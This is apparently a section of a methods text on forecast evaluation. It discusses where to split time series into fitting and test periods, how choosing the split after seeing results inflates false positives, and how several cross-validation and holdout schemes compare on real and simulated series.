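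The predictor passes at the first two cuts and fails at the last, although its effect was the same in every month. It fails at the last cut because 80% of the evidence came before the test began. Hansen and Timmermann conclude that their result raises "serious questions" about using out-of-sample tests for this purpose. Diebold agrees that in such settings splitting the sample reduces power without a compensating benefit.

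This argument is strong, but it applies to the narrow question of whether a coefficient in a linear regression is zero. A researcher who trains a neural network and uses validation scores to decide when to stop has no equivalent full-sample test, and neither does someone who wants to evaluate a panel of experts. The argument also depends on the relationship staying the same over time.

### When the relationship changes

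A structural break is a date at which the relationship between variables changes. Clark and McCracken (2002), in *Forecast-Based Model Selection in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, studied predictors that are useful for only part of the sample. They simulated series of 200 observations with a break in the middle and started the test period after observation 167. The table shows how often each test, at the 5% level, favoured the model with the predictor. The encompassing test checks whether forecasts from the model with the predictor add information to forecasts from the model without it.

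| When the predictor works | In-sample F-test | Out-of-sample MSE test | Out-of-sample encompassing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 observations | 95.7% | 11.6% | 34.1% |
| Last 100 observations | 95.5% | 96.0% | 97.1% |

The in-sample test gave almost the same result whether the predictor had stopped working or had just started, because it detects a relationship that existed at some point in the sample, unless opposite effects cancel out. Forecasting observation 201 requires knowing which case applies, and the out-of-sample tests with a late cut were much more informative about that.

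An early cut loses much of this advantage. Clark and McCracken worked out a simple case in which one model always forecasts zero and the other forecasts the average so far. The true mean is nonzero for the first fraction b of the sample and zero after that. Under the recursive scheme, the average beats zero over the whole test period only if b² is greater than ρ. The average forecasts better than zero between the cut and the break, but worse after the break because it still reflects the old mean.

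In a series of 120 months, with a cut after month 96, the mean has to differ from zero until about month 107 for the average to beat a forecast of zero. With a cut after month 24, the mean only has to differ from zero until about month 54, so the test could favour a model that has been worse than a forecast of zero for more than five years. The same problem appeared in the simulations with a predictor. When the test began after observation 67 and the predictor stopped working after observation 150, the MSE test still favoured the larger model 86% of the time.

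Clark and McCracken forecast quarterly growth in US gross domestic product from past growth and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The gap was a highly significant predictor over the full sample, from 1954 to 2000, but it improved forecasts only for 1971–85, not for 1986–2000. They estimate that the gap's coefficient fell from 2.04 to 0.35 in 1984, and simulations with such a break reproduced the pattern in the tests. The full-sample test would have misled an economist preparing forecasts in 2001.

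Inoue and Kilian, by contrast, consider an out-of-sample test to have failed if it misses a relationship that existed for part of the sample. They conclude that in-sample tests may be more robust to breaks. This is reasonable for an economist who wants to know whether interest rates ever predicted growth, but it doesn't help a forecaster who needs a relationship that still holds.

When the relationship between the variables changes over time, a longer test period may also provide weaker evidence. Hansen and Timmermann compared a model of monthly American inflation that used only past inflation with one that added four summary measures of 131 economic series. The p-values were close to 1 for the longest test periods, which began in the 1970s. They dropped below 0.10 when the test began between 1980 and 1982, after the Federal Reserve had changed its monetary policy. If the relationship had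 been stable, the longest test periods should have had the most power. Even the lowest p-value was not significant after correcting for the number of split points tried, so the results from the later starting dates do not establish that the extra measures helped.

The timing of a break matters as much as the length of the test. If the analyst knows about a change, such as a new monetary policy, from evidence other than the forecasting results, starting the test period after the change measures performance under current conditions but leaves fewer forecasts to evaluate. A late cut may not help much if a useful relationship began only recently. In Clark and McCracken's simulations with a cut after observation 167, the encompassing test detected a useful predictor in 66% of cases when the predictor started working after observation 150, but in only 29% when it started after observation 175.

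### Accuracy is not the same as a nonzero coefficient

Another reason to split the data is that forecasters may care about accuracy, not the coefficient itself. Clark and McCracken explain that, for nested models, a test of accuracy with the true coefficients is in effect a test of whether the larger model's extra coefficients are zero. Such a test can correctly favour the larger model even when the smaller one has a lower MSE in practice.

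A predictor can improve forecasts without being statistically significant, so an analyst who drops every insignificant predictor will drop some that would have helped. Leaving a predictor out increases the expected squared forecast error by c²/T, as a share of the noise variance. Estimating its coefficient on all T observations increases the error by about 1/T, so including the predictor helps whenever c is greater than 1. But a two-sided full-sample test at the 5% level detects a predictor with c = 1.5 only about a third of the time.

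The opposite mistake is also possible. Over 120 months, a predictor with c = 3 is worth 9/120, or 7.5% of the noise variance. If the analyst re-estimates the model on rolling 12-month windows, the penalty for estimating one coefficient is at least 1/12, or 8.3%. The predictor is real and likely to be significant in the full sample, but it makes these forecasts worse. An out-of-sample comparison using the same 12-month windows would directly measure how much worse.

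Clark and McCracken's 2002 study contains a similar case. Adding stock-price growth to a model of industrial production raised the MSE considerably in 1986–2000, although the encompassing test suggested that stock prices still held some useful information. Hansen and Timmermann, like Inoue and Kilian, accept measuring real-time forecasting accuracy as a legitimate use of out-of-sample tests. Both pairs object to using such tests to find out whether a coefficient is zero.

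### Which aim favours which cut

A full-sample test is the best way to test whether a predictor has any value in a stable linear relationship, and it should be one-sided if theory predicts the coefficient's sign. If the test has to use actual forecasts, the evidence favours a split at the midpoint or earlier, with enough data before it to estimate every coefficient reasonably well. A late split is better for testing whether the predictor *still* has value, but the short test period gives the test low power, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the predictor has stopped working.

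The best split is less obvious when the goal is to estimate the error of a model that the analyst will refit on all the data and deploy. An early cut overstates that error, and a late cut gives a noisy score. We can measure the combined effect by taking the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error, using the formulas from the previous section. This gives the typical distance between the test MSE and the refitted model's expected squared error. For 120 months and the fixed scheme, with independent forecast errors, that distance is roughly as follows, as a percentage of the noise variance.

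| Model | Cut after month 24 | Cut after month 60 | Cut after month 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| Regression with ten predictors | 72% | 25% | 32% |

The best of these cuts is the earliest for the mean forecast and the middle one for the regression, and neither is at 80%. But the score at month 60 overstates the regression's later error by about 11% of the noise variance, so an analyst who wants a confidence interval centred on the right value should cut later, as Calhoun's conditions require. A recent change in the series is another reason to cut later, because scores from before the change may be a poor guide to future errors.

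When choosing between models, the split point matters most if one model has many more coefficients than the other. An early split favours the smaller model, so the fitting period should be long enough that the ranking is unlikely to change when both models are refitted on all the data. When the models have about the same number of coefficients, this bias is small, and the analyst can split earlier to obtain more forecasts. For simple regressions in a stable setting, the analyst can avoid splitting the data altogether by using an information criterion such as Akaike's.

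Neural networks usually need validation data for this purpose, so the three-way splits used in machine learning are sound in principle, though no theory supports 6:2:2 or 7:1:2 in particular. With 7:1:2, all the choices depend on a validation period half as long as the test period. That may be enough for weather readings taken every ten minutes, but a ten-year monthly series would have only one year of validation data, or 12 observations.

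## What happens when the split point is chosen after seeing the results?

The false rejection rates in the previous section assume the analyst fixed the split point before seeing any results. Split mining means trying several split points and reporting the one that most favours a model. The model stays the same, and each test may be done correctly. Hansen and Timmermann worked out how often this search makes a useless model look significantly better than its benchmark.

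### A forecast of the mean against a forecast of zero

Their example uses the simplest pair of nested models. The observations vary independently around a constant mean β. One model forecasts each test month by the average of all earlier months, and the benchmark always forecasts zero. The test statistic S from the previous section then becomes:

S = Σ [yₜ² − (yₜ − ȳₜ₋₁)²] / σ²

Here ȳₜ₋₁ is the average up to the previous month, and a high S favours the estimated mean.

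The link between S and the Wald statistic W is easy to derive in this example. Over the first t months, W(t), the squared t-statistic of the average, is tȳₜ²/σ². Each new month changes W by roughly that month's term in S plus yₜ²/(tσ²). When β is zero, the second piece averages 1/t, so over the test period these pieces add up to about −ln ρ. Rearranging gives the relation from the previous section:

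S ≈ W(T) − W(R) + ln ρ

If β is zero, S has the same large-sample distribution as before, √(1 − ρ)(Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln ρ. This distribution gives the critical value and p-value for any split point fixed in advance.

W(T) is the same for every split point, so someone who chooses the split after seeing the results is in effect searching for a date with a low W(R). The test results look best when the average up to the split happens to be close to zero, because almost all the evidence for a nonzero mean then falls in the test period.

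Suppose the average of a 120-month series has a t-statistic of 1.3. An ordinary full-sample test gives a p-value of 0.19, so chance could easily explain it. But the t-statistic wandered on its way to 1.3:

| Cut after month | t-statistic up to the cut | S | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.9 | −0.73 | about 1.2 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.00 | about 1.6 |
| 96 | 0.2 | 1.43 | about 1.2 |

The model fails at the first two split points and passes at the third because the last two years happened to be high. If an analyst reports only the third result, readers see an ordinary 80:20 split and can't tell that it was the third attempt.

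### Why the critical value depends on the cut

With two extra predictors and constant noise variance, the distribution of S has an exact formula. The critical value for a false rejection rate of α is

2[ln ρ − √(1 − ρ) ln(2α)]

The table gives this value for α = 5%. It also shows the median of S when both predictors are useless, and the p-value when the two models have the same MSE in the test period.

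| Split fraction (ρ) | Median S if the predictors are useless | 5% critical value | p-value if the MSEs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.61 | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | −1.39 | 1.87 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | −0.21 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

The critical value at ρ = 0.1 is negative, so the test can favour the larger model even if it forecast slightly worse than the smaller one. With such an early split, the first forecasts rely on very few observations, and two useless coefficients would typically add 4.61σ² to the larger model's total squared error. A loss of only 0.2σ² is therefore evidence that the extra predictors have some value.

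The same tie between two models can therefore be significant if the split is early but not if it is late. Readers cannot judge significance from the MSEs alone or apply one critical value to every split. Before this formula, researchers used critical values that McCracken simulated in 2007. His value at ρ = 0.5 was 1.80, close enough to 1.87 that few earlier conclusions would change.

### How often a search succeeds by chance

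If the cut is fixed in advance, a useless predictor's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is below 0.05 in 5% of samples. The smallest p-value from many cuts is below 0.05 more often. Hansen and Timmermann simulated 10,000 series in which the extra predictors had no value, and tested each series at every cut from 10% to 90% of the sample. The table shows how often at least one cut gave a significant result.

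| Extra predictors | Tests at the 10% level | Tests at the 5% level | Tests at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8% | 14.8% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 17.2% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 36.1% | 21.1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 22.0% | 5.5% |

With one extra predictor, searching for the most significant split point raises the false rejection rate of a 5% test to 14.8%. This is a small increase for a search over thousands of split points, because neighbouring splits share nearly all of their test data and so give the researcher few new chances of a false positive. Picking the best of about three independent tests would produce the same rate, since the chance that at least one of n such tests is falsely significant is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

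Trying even a few split points and keeping the best result can produce most of the false positives that an exhaustive search would. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, simulated series of 200 observations with rolling estimation, where the window length R also determines when the test period starts. With a single window length, a nominal 5% test falsely rejected the null hypothesis in about 5% to 7% of cases. Trying five lengths and keeping the best result raised this to 14.4%, and trying every length from 30 to 170 raised it to 19.9%.

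When the predictor is useless, a search over possible cuts is most likely to find the smallest p-value between 80% and 90% of the sample. Searching that range alone gives a false rejection rate above 10% with one extra predictor. Results vary more from one cut to the next at late cuts because moving the cut from 80% to 90% removes half of the test period, whereas moving it from 10% to 20% removes only a ninth. If the predictor has a strong effect, however, the smallest p-value usually comes from an early cut.

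Hansen and Timmermann conclude that short test periods carry a higher risk of false findings, which is true only if someone chose the split point after seeing the results. If the split point was fixed in advance, a short test period has a false rejection rate of about 5% in large samples, like any other, though its power is low. But readers seldom know how an author chose the split point, so a significant result is more convincing to them when it comes from a long test period.

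### When each author tries only one cut

A research community can search over split points without anyone intending to. Suppose twenty teams test whether the same useless predictor forecasts the same series, and each team fixes a different split point in advance and runs one test. Each team has a 5% chance of a false finding, but the chance that at least one team gets one is closer to 15%, because the teams all use the same history and have together carried out much of the search in the simulations.

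This does no harm if all twenty results are published and read together. But if journals prefer significant results, readers mainly see the smallest p-values. Later researchers may also adopt a cut because it worked in an earlier paper, so their choice depends on past results even if they did no searching themselves. The p-value will then be misleading even when an author truthfully reports trying only one cut.

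Common rules for choosing the split point differ enough that choosing it after seeing the results can matter. Some authors report results for more than one split. Hansen and Timmermann cite a study of stock returns that reports results for three test periods, starting in 1965, 1976 and 2000 and all ending in 2005. This is better than reporting one period because readers can see whether the result depends on the start date, but researchers can still choose which three dates to report after seeing the results.

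### A stricter threshold for the smallest p-value

Hansen and Timmermann propose a test that remains valid after a full search over split points. The analyst computes the p-value at every split point from 10% to 90% of the sample and compares the smallest with a threshold that accounts for the search. To keep the false-positive rate at 5%, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% with one extra predictor and below 1.1% with two. With three to five, the threshold is slightly below 1%, since a 1% threshold gives false positives in 5.3% to 5.5% of simulations. For a 10% false-positive rate, the thresholds range from 2.9% with one extra predictor to 2.0% with five.

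They search for the smallest p-value rather than the largest S because the centre and spread of S change with the split point. If the predictors were useless, the largest S would still come more often from some split points than others, whereas p-values would have the same distribution at every split point.

In the 120-month example, the cut after month 96 has a p-value of about 4%. This is well above 1.3% and also above 2.9%, so the result is not significant even at the 10% level once we account for the search over split points.

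The threshold assumes the worst case, a search over every cut. It is too strict for an analyst who fixed one cut in advance, and using it then reduces statistical power. It is closer to right for someone who tried five cuts, because even a short search substantially raises the false-positive rate.

### Stock returns and inflation

Hansen and Timmermann applied this test to 1,020 monthly returns on the S&P 500 index of American shares, from January 1926 to December 2010. The benchmark forecasts each month's return as the average of past returns. The larger model adds the default spread, the difference in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds. They varied the start of the test period between July 1934 and May 2002 and always ended it in December 2010.

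The result depended on when the test began. For tests that began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, the p-values were consistently below 5–10%. For tests that began earlier or later, the improvement was not significant. One reason is that returns were unusually predictable after the first oil shock in the 1970s, so a test that starts too late leaves out the period that favours the model. The smallest p-value was 3.4%. A researcher who reported only that split could claim significance at the 5% level, but after accounting for the search over split points, the p-value would have to be below 2.9% to be significant even at the 10% level.

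A model using the dividend yield, which is the past year's dividends divided by the current share price, did much better. Its smallest p-value was below 0.001, so it remained significant after the adjustment. The evidence was strongest for tests that started in the mid-1930s or from the late 1990s onward. In a 2011 draft, which used data ending in 2008, Hansen and Timmermann had found predictability only in the tests with late starts, and suggested that a structural break might explain it. Passing the adjusted test means that the search alone is unlikely to explain the result, but it doesn't show that the relationship was stable.

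Their second example is the inflation model from the previous section, with its four extra predictors. For the longest test period, which began in 1973, S was about −23. If the noise variance were constant, S would average about −9 at that cut with four useless predictors, so the larger model had forecast very badly. S rose almost continuously as the start of the test period moved later, and ended just above zero. The smallest p-value was about 0.02, which would be significant at the 5% level if the cut had been fixed in advance, but not at the threshold of just under 1% that applies when the cut is chosen after seeing the results.

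A researcher could reasonably argue for starting the test after the Federal Reserve's change of policy in 1979. Hansen and Timmermann therefore repeated the analysis using only data from 1983 onwards. The smallest p-value was 0.035, which after the adjustment is not significant even at the 10% level. A researcher with a good reason for choosing a split date can test at that date without the stricter threshold, but only if they had that reason before seeing which dates gave significant results.

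### Twenty-one predictors of stock returns

For many predictors of stock returns, the results depend on the starting date. Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, examined 21 predictors of the equity premium, the return on shares in excess of the return on Treasury bills. Fifteen were traditional financial measures, such as interest rates and dividend ratios, and six were meant to capture investors' mood, such as the number of companies going public. For each predictor, they plotted the p-value at every split point from 5% to 95% of the data.

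These are some of their verdicts on whether a predictor improved on the average of past returns:

| Predictor | Test start dates that favoured it |
|---|---|
| Dividend-to-price ratio | Until about 1973, then from the late 1990s to about 2002 |
| Book-to-market ratio | Until about 1950, then briefly around 2000 |
| Treasury bill rate | Until the start of the 1970s |
| Default yield spread | Mid-1950s to mid-1960s |
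| Share of equity in new issues | Most dates, except much of the 1990s |
| Inflation | None |

The Treasury bill rate helps to predict returns in a test that starts in 1965, but not in one that starts in 1980. A researcher could give a sensible reason for choosing either date. For tests that started between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, Kolev and Karapandza found that only two of the 21 predictors were of any use, and even those failed for some of those start dates.

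A plot of the p-value for every split date makes selective reporting much harder, because readers can see whether a result holds at most dates or only a few. But readers can easily misread the plot, because all the test periods end on the same date. Low p-values across ten years of split dates may reflect one episode of good forecasts that all those test periods include. If the p-value rises in 1973, the predictor's record from then to the end of the data was not good enough to keep it low, but the predictor did not necessarily stop working that year.

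### Averages and maximums over all cuts

Interpreting plots requires judgement, and a reader may want a single answer to whether the predictor has any value. Inoue and Rossi propose two tests that give one. The analyst computes a test statistic for every window length in a range, then takes either the maximum or the average. Each test has its own critical values, which account for the search across windows. Inoue and Rossi recommend leaving out windows shorter than 15% or longer than 85% of the sample, partly to keep researchers from choosing the range that gives the result they want.

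These tests can also detect relationships that a single cut would miss. In one simulation with 200 observations, a predictor worked for the first 80 and then lost all value. The maximum test detected it 94% of the time and the average test 65%, compared with 23% for a test with a rolling window of 80 observations. When a weaker predictor worked throughout, all three tests had power between 77% and 83%, so allowing for the search reduced power only slightly in these simulations. But the first case shows that the maximum test, like the full-sample test in the previous section, can favour a predictor that no longer works.

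Allowing for a search can even strengthen the evidence. Inoue and Rossi compared two economic models of monthly exchange rates with a forecast of no change. With a single window of 120 months, a model based on interest rates was significantly better for Canada and Italy, and one based on inflation and output was significantly better for Canada and the United Kingdom. The maximum test gave much stronger evidence for both models, mainly because they did well with shorter windows. Inoue and Rossi think the relationships in these models were unstable, in which case forecasts based on recent data would be better.

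### Thresholds that depend on the predictor

The critical values for these tests come from large-sample theory, and they can be badly wrong for some financial data. The dividend-to-price ratio is an extreme case. It changes very slowly, with a correlation of about 0.99 between one month and the next. Because the ratio is divided by the share price, an unexpected fall in prices lowers returns and raises the ratio in the same month. The unexpected movements in returns and the ratio have a correlation of −0.98.

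Kolev and Karapandza simulated 10,000 series of 1,020 months with these properties but no true predictability. At a nominal 5% level, Inoue and Rossi's maximum test falsely rejected the null hypothesis in 13.25% of cases, and their average test did so in 9.81%. The maximum test was meant to correct a false rejection rate of roughly 15% to 20%, so it only partly corrected that rate for this kind of predictor.

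Their alternative is a bootstrap, which builds thresholds from artificial data that resemble the real series. It has four steps:

1. Fit one regression that predicts returns from the predictor, and another that predicts the predictor from its own previous value. Keep the pairs of monthly errors from the two regressions.
2. Generate an artificial history by drawing pairs of errors at random, with the predictor's effect on returns set to zero. Drawing the errors in pairs preserves the correlation between them.
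3. Run the forecast comparison on this history at every cut, and record the average and the maximum of the test statistics.
4. Repeat this for 9,999 histories. The p-value is the share of histories with a larger average, or a larger maximum, than the real data.

In the same simulations, thresholds from this bootstrap gave false rejection rates of 6.4% for the maximum and 5.5% for the average. These rates are slightly too low because they use thresholds averaged over many bootstrap runs. When Kolev and Karapandza ran the complete procedure separately on 300 simulated series, the rates were 8.0% and 6.7%. They attribute part of the excess to the small number of repetitions. The average test was also more powerful, detecting a realistic effect about 66% of the time compared with about 58% for the maximum, so it seems the better choice for this kind of data.

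The bootstrap weakens the most impressive result from the earlier example, in which the dividend yield passed Hansen and Timmermann's test with a p-value below 0.001. Kolev and Karapandza call this predictor the dividend-to-price ratio, and on data for the same period their bootstrap gives p-values of 0.045 for the average and 0.051 for the maximum. The two papers used different test statistics, so the thresholds may not explain the whole difference. But Hansen and Timmermann's thresholds also don't account for how slowly the predictor changes or how closely its movements follow returns, and Kolev and Karapandza expect them to fail for the same reason. They did not simulate that test, so how much it over-rejects is unknown. For the default spread, the bootstrap p-values are 0.29 and 0.23, consistent with the earlier conclusion that its success depended on the split point.

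Out-of-sample tests that don't depend on the choice of split date largely agree with ordinary full-sample tests. Of the five predictors with the strongest full-sample results, three passed at least one of the two bootstrap tests at the 5% level, and a fourth had a p-value of 0.06. None of the predictors that were insignificant in the full sample passed either test, even at the 10% level. This supports Inoue and Kilian's argument that splitting the sample adds little when the question is about a coefficient. It also suggests that some of the well-known conflicts between in-sample and out-of-sample findings come from the choice of split date.

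### Agreeing on one cut

A simpler remedy is for researchers to agree on a split point. In the 2011 draft, Hansen and Timmermann suggest that researchers always report the p-value for a split at 50% of the sample, alongside the p-value for their preferred split. If they claim a finding only when both are below 0.05, the false rejection rate cannot exceed about 5%, however they chose the other split. This requires no new thresholds or simulations, but it reduces power because a real effect has to be significant at both splits.

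Even when the split is set at a fixed percentage of the data, a researcher can move it by changing where the sample starts or ends. The midpoint of data from 1926 to 2010 is in mid-1968, early enough for the Treasury bill rate to do well in the tests. If the data start in 1947 instead, as they do in some studies, the midpoint moves to the beginning of 1979, by which time the Treasury bill rate was failing as a predictor. A convention for the split percentage therefore has to cover the first and last observations too.

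The formal tests have the same gap. They correct for the choice of cut or window within a given sample, but not for trying several start dates, forecast horizons or variable definitions. Searching over models requires its own correction, though the bootstrap can be extended to cover a list of predictors. The tests' published critical values also apply mainly to regressions. An analyst comparing neural networks could still plot the scores for several cuts, but would have to retrain the networks for each one and would have no published critical values to use. The practical safeguard in that case is to write down the cut, the sample dates and the scoring rule before computing any test score.

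## Do several test periods remove the dependence on one split point?

Fixing the split point in advance prevents split mining, but the score still depends on what happened after that date. Averaging scores over several test periods reduces the effect of any single event, such as a strike or a boom. Some dependence remains because the analyst still has to choose where testing starts, and all the periods come from the same history.

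### What each method fits and scores

The table compares the main methods on 120 months of data. Each row shows the round in which the method scores months 85 to 96, except the rows for the single holdout and ordinary cross-validation.

| Method | Fits on months | Scores months | Scored over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single holdout | 1–96 | 97–120 | 97–120, once |
| Rolling origin, growing window | 1–84 | 85–96 | 13–120, once each |
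| Rolling origin, sliding window | 73–84 | 85–96 | 13–120, once each |
| Repeated holdout | 13–84 | 85–96 | Random stretches of 73–120 |
| Blocked cross-validation | 1–84 and 97–120 | 85–96 | 1–120, once each |
| Blocked cross-validation with gaps | 1–79 and 102–120 | 85–96 | 1–120, once each |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 108 random months | The other 12 | 1–120, once each |

Rolling-origin evaluation here moves forward a year at a time. It fits the model on the first year and scores its forecasts for the second, then fits on the first two years and scores the third, and so on. Machine-learning texts call this time series cross-validation or prequential evaluation. Every forecast uses only earlier data, but the first rounds have very little data to fit on. For the regression with ten predictors, the estimation penalty is 1,000% of the noise variance with 12 fitting months and 10% with 108.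 The average penalty is 135% over all nine rounds and 27% without the first.

Repeated holdout usually runs ten rounds. Each round picks a random cut point, fits the model on the 60% of the sample just before it, and scores the forecasts on the 10% just after it. Every training window has the same length, so no round has as little training data as the first rounds above, but the method never scores forecasts for the first 60% of the series.

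Blocked cross-validation divides the series into blocks of consecutive months, called folds, and tests a model on each fold after fitting it on all the others, including later ones. This assumes that the series is stationary, so that data from after a fold are as useful for fitting the model as data from before it. The version with gaps also drops a few observations on each side of the test fold from the training data, because they share values with it.

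Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the months first, which scatters the scored months throughout the series. Leaving a gap around each one would then remove much of the fitting data. With ten folds and a gap of five months on each side of every scored month, the loss would be about 65%.

### When shuffling an autoregression is valid

An autoregression predicts a series from its own last p values. The analyst turns the series into rows, each holding one month's value and the p values before it. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles whole rows, so each outcome keeps its own history. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that this method can be used for autoregressions if the model's errors are uncorrelated. The errors are uncorrelated when the model captures everything predictable, because only random noise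 is left in each row. If the model leaves out an important past value, it makes similar errors in neighbouring months. The rows used to fit the model are then no longer independent of the rows used to score it, and the score is likely to be too good.

Hewamalage and colleagues recommend using the Ljung-Box test to check for correlation between errors at several distances in time. A model that overfits will usually pass, but one that underfits will fail and needs improving anyway. *CVar*, by Caceres and Hyndman, documents a function in the statistical language R that runs the cross-validation with random or blocked folds and lets the user set the number of distances to test, which is 24 by default. Shuffling isn't suitable for exponential smoothing or recurrent neural networks, because they work through a series in order and can't easily skip the withheld months.

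Cross-validation may be biased even when a model's errors are uncorrelated. *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (Lusompa, 2025) shows that the bias remains in general, even for vector autoregressions (in which several series predict each other) and for models whose errors are martingale-like, meaning roughly that past data do not predict them. One possible cause is that the noise in a scored month carries into the predictors of later rows and so affects the fitted coefficients. Finite-sample bias normally shrinks as the data grow, so it matters most for short series. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend cross-validation for those same series, because rolling origins would leave the first rounds with too little data.

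### Which method best estimates future error?

In the published version of their study, Cerqueira and colleagues compared eleven methods of estimating a model's root mean squared error, using 174 real series and three kinds of synthetic series. They set aside the last 30% of each series and applied every method to the first 70%. They then refitted the model on the whole 70% and measured its actual error on the last 30%. A method's score was the absolute difference between its estimate and the actual error, and they ranked the methods on each series.

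The real series had at least 500 observations each, and a statistical test classified 97 as stationary and 77 as non-stationary. The synthetic series were all stationary, with 200 observations and 1,000 simulations of each kind. These are the results for a model that predicts with a set of fitted rules:

| Series | Best average rank |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, depends on its last three values | Rolling origin with a gap before each test block |
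| Synthetic, depends on the last random shock | Blocked cross-validation with gaps |
| Synthetic, seasonal | Rolling origin with a sliding window |
| Real, stationary | Blocked cross-validation |
| Real, non-stationary | Repeated holdout |

The single holdout did worse than blocked cross-validation on all three kinds of synthetic series and worse than repeated holdout on both groups of real series. This supports using several test periods, as Tashman recommended. But the ranks varied so much from series to series that no method was reliably best. Ordinary cross-validation had the worst average rank on the non-stationary series.

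Most methods overestimated the future error, as expected when they fit on less data than the final model. Ordinary cross-validation tended to underestimate it, which is more dangerous because it can lead someone to use a forecast that isn't good enough.

Some of these rankings are unstable. In the 2019 version of the study, Cerqueira and colleagues had only 31 stationary real series, and ordinary cross-validation had the best average rank on them, but it was among the worst methods with 97 series. For non-stationary series, repeated holdout was among the best methods in both versions. Cerqueira and colleagues also measured the "actual" error on a single test period, the last 30% of each series, so they judged the methods against a score that depends on one split point.

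Hewamalage and colleagues object that the study's models had no means of handling non-stationary data. A random forest, for example, cannot extend a trend beyond the values it has seen, and comparing evaluation methods on poor forecasts has limited value. They also argue that the best method depends on the kind of change:

- If the series has a regular trend or seasonal pattern, the analyst can remove it and cross-validate the model on the stationary remainder.
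- If the series is changing gradually, a test period at the end is better because it already reflects some of the change.
- If a sudden break occurs after the data end, every method will underestimate the error.

This is a better guide than the labels "stationary" and "non-stationary", but the analyst has to know what kind of change to expect.

### Which method picks the best model?

A method can estimate errors badly and still rank models correctly. If it underestimates every model's error by 10%, the best model still ranks first. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, therefore tested how well ten methods choose among 50 models. They used 3,111 series, of which 2,937 were daily series from the M4 competition, a large forecasting contest. They used each method to pick a model from the first 70% of a series, then compared that model's error on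 the last 30% with the lowest error any of the models achieved there. The loss is the median percentage by which the chosen model's root mean squared error exceeded the best model's.

| Method | Picked the best model | Loss, all series | Loss, series under 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling origin, growing window | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Blocked cross-validation | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% |
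| Blocked cross-validation with gaps | 10% | 0.30% | 1.28% |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% |
| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Single holdout | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% |

Every method usually missed the best of the 50 models, although picking at random would have found it only 2% of the time. These misses typically did little harm because many of the models were almost equally good, but every method made large mistakes on some series. The single holdout was clearly the worst, with about twice the loss of the best method. The other methods differed little, even when the data were shuffled. The choice of method therefore matters less for choosing a model than for reporting the model's future error.

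Cerqueira and colleagues also tried dropping the first 40% of the rolling-origin rounds, which had the least training data. They report that this helped on short series, but the evidence is mixed. When they averaged each model's errors over the rounds, the loss on short series was 1.39% with or without the early rounds. When they averaged each model's rank instead, dropping those rounds lowered the loss from 1.44% to 1.30%. On longer series, dropping the early rounds made the loss slightly larger.

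### Using in-sample errors to cancel noise

All these methods discard the in-sample errors because they are too small. *Optimal Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation Under Stationarity* (Staněk, 2021) shows how to use them without making the score too optimistic. If something unpredictable happens in month 18, a model tested on that month has a large error, and the same model usually has a large error there even when it is fitted on data that include month 18. The in-sample error therefore shows how much of the test error was due to chance.

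In Staněk's example there are 20 observations, with 16 for fitting and four for testing. The usual score gives each of the four test errors a weight of 0.25. Staněk's estimator keeps those weights, fits the model a second time on observations 5 to 20, and adds the in-sample errors of both fits with these weights:

| Observations | Weight, model fitted on 1–16 | Weight, model fitted on 5–20 | Sum |
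|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.048 | not used | 0.048 |
| 5–8 | 0.096 | −0.048 | 0.048 |
| 9–12 | 0.146 | −0.096 | 0.050 |
| 13–16 | 0.197 | −0.146 | 0.051 |
| 17–20 | 0.250 (test errors) | −0.197 | 0.053 |

Suppose an unexpected value at observation 18 raises the squared error by 8 in both fits. The usual score rises by 0.25 × 8 = 2.0. The new score rises by only 0.053 × 8, or about 0.4, because the negative weight cancels most of the effect.

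Subtracting the errors on observations 17 to 20 would by itself make the score too low. The estimator offsets this by adding the first model's errors on observations 13 to 16, with the same size of weight. Each group is the last four observations in its model's fitting window, so if the series is stationary, their expected errors are equal and the two terms cancel on average. The same holds for each earlier position in the window. The in-sample errors therefore reduce the noise in the score without changing its expected value.

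In the last column, each observation has a total weight of about 0.05, or 1/20, so noise that affects both fits equally is averaged over all 20 observations instead of four. In Staněk's simulations of a simple autoregression with 100 fitting and 25 test observations, the variance of the score fell to 25% of its usual value, which halves the standard error. This is close to the 20% that the averaging suggests. The gain should be smaller for a neural network that fits its training data almost perfectly, because its in-sample errors are near zero and have little noise to cancel.

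Staněk then tried the estimator on all 100,000 series of the M4 competition, which range from yearly to hourly data. It predicted the percentage error that two standard automatic methods would make on the withheld end of each series. The mean squared error of these predictions was lower than with the usual score, by 13.0% for exponential smoothing and 10.6% for ARIMA, a family of models based on past values and past errors. The forecasts themselves did not change.

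These gains are much smaller than in the simulations, partly because each series' actual error comes from a short test period and contains noise that no estimator could predict. Staněk roughly calculates that the reduction would be about twice as large if measured against the true expected error. About 90% of the series had a trend, which violates the method's main assumption. The method still helped, though for daily series the overall change was not significant with either forecasting method.

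The estimator barely improved the choice between the two forecasting methods. It picked the better one for 56.1% of the series, compared with 55.8% for the usual score. Scoring two models on the same months already cancels much of the noise they share, so there is less left to remove. Akaike's criterion picked correctly only 51.2% of the time, but Hewamalage and colleagues point out that it can't be compared between exponential smoothing and ARIMA, because their likelihoods are calculated differently.

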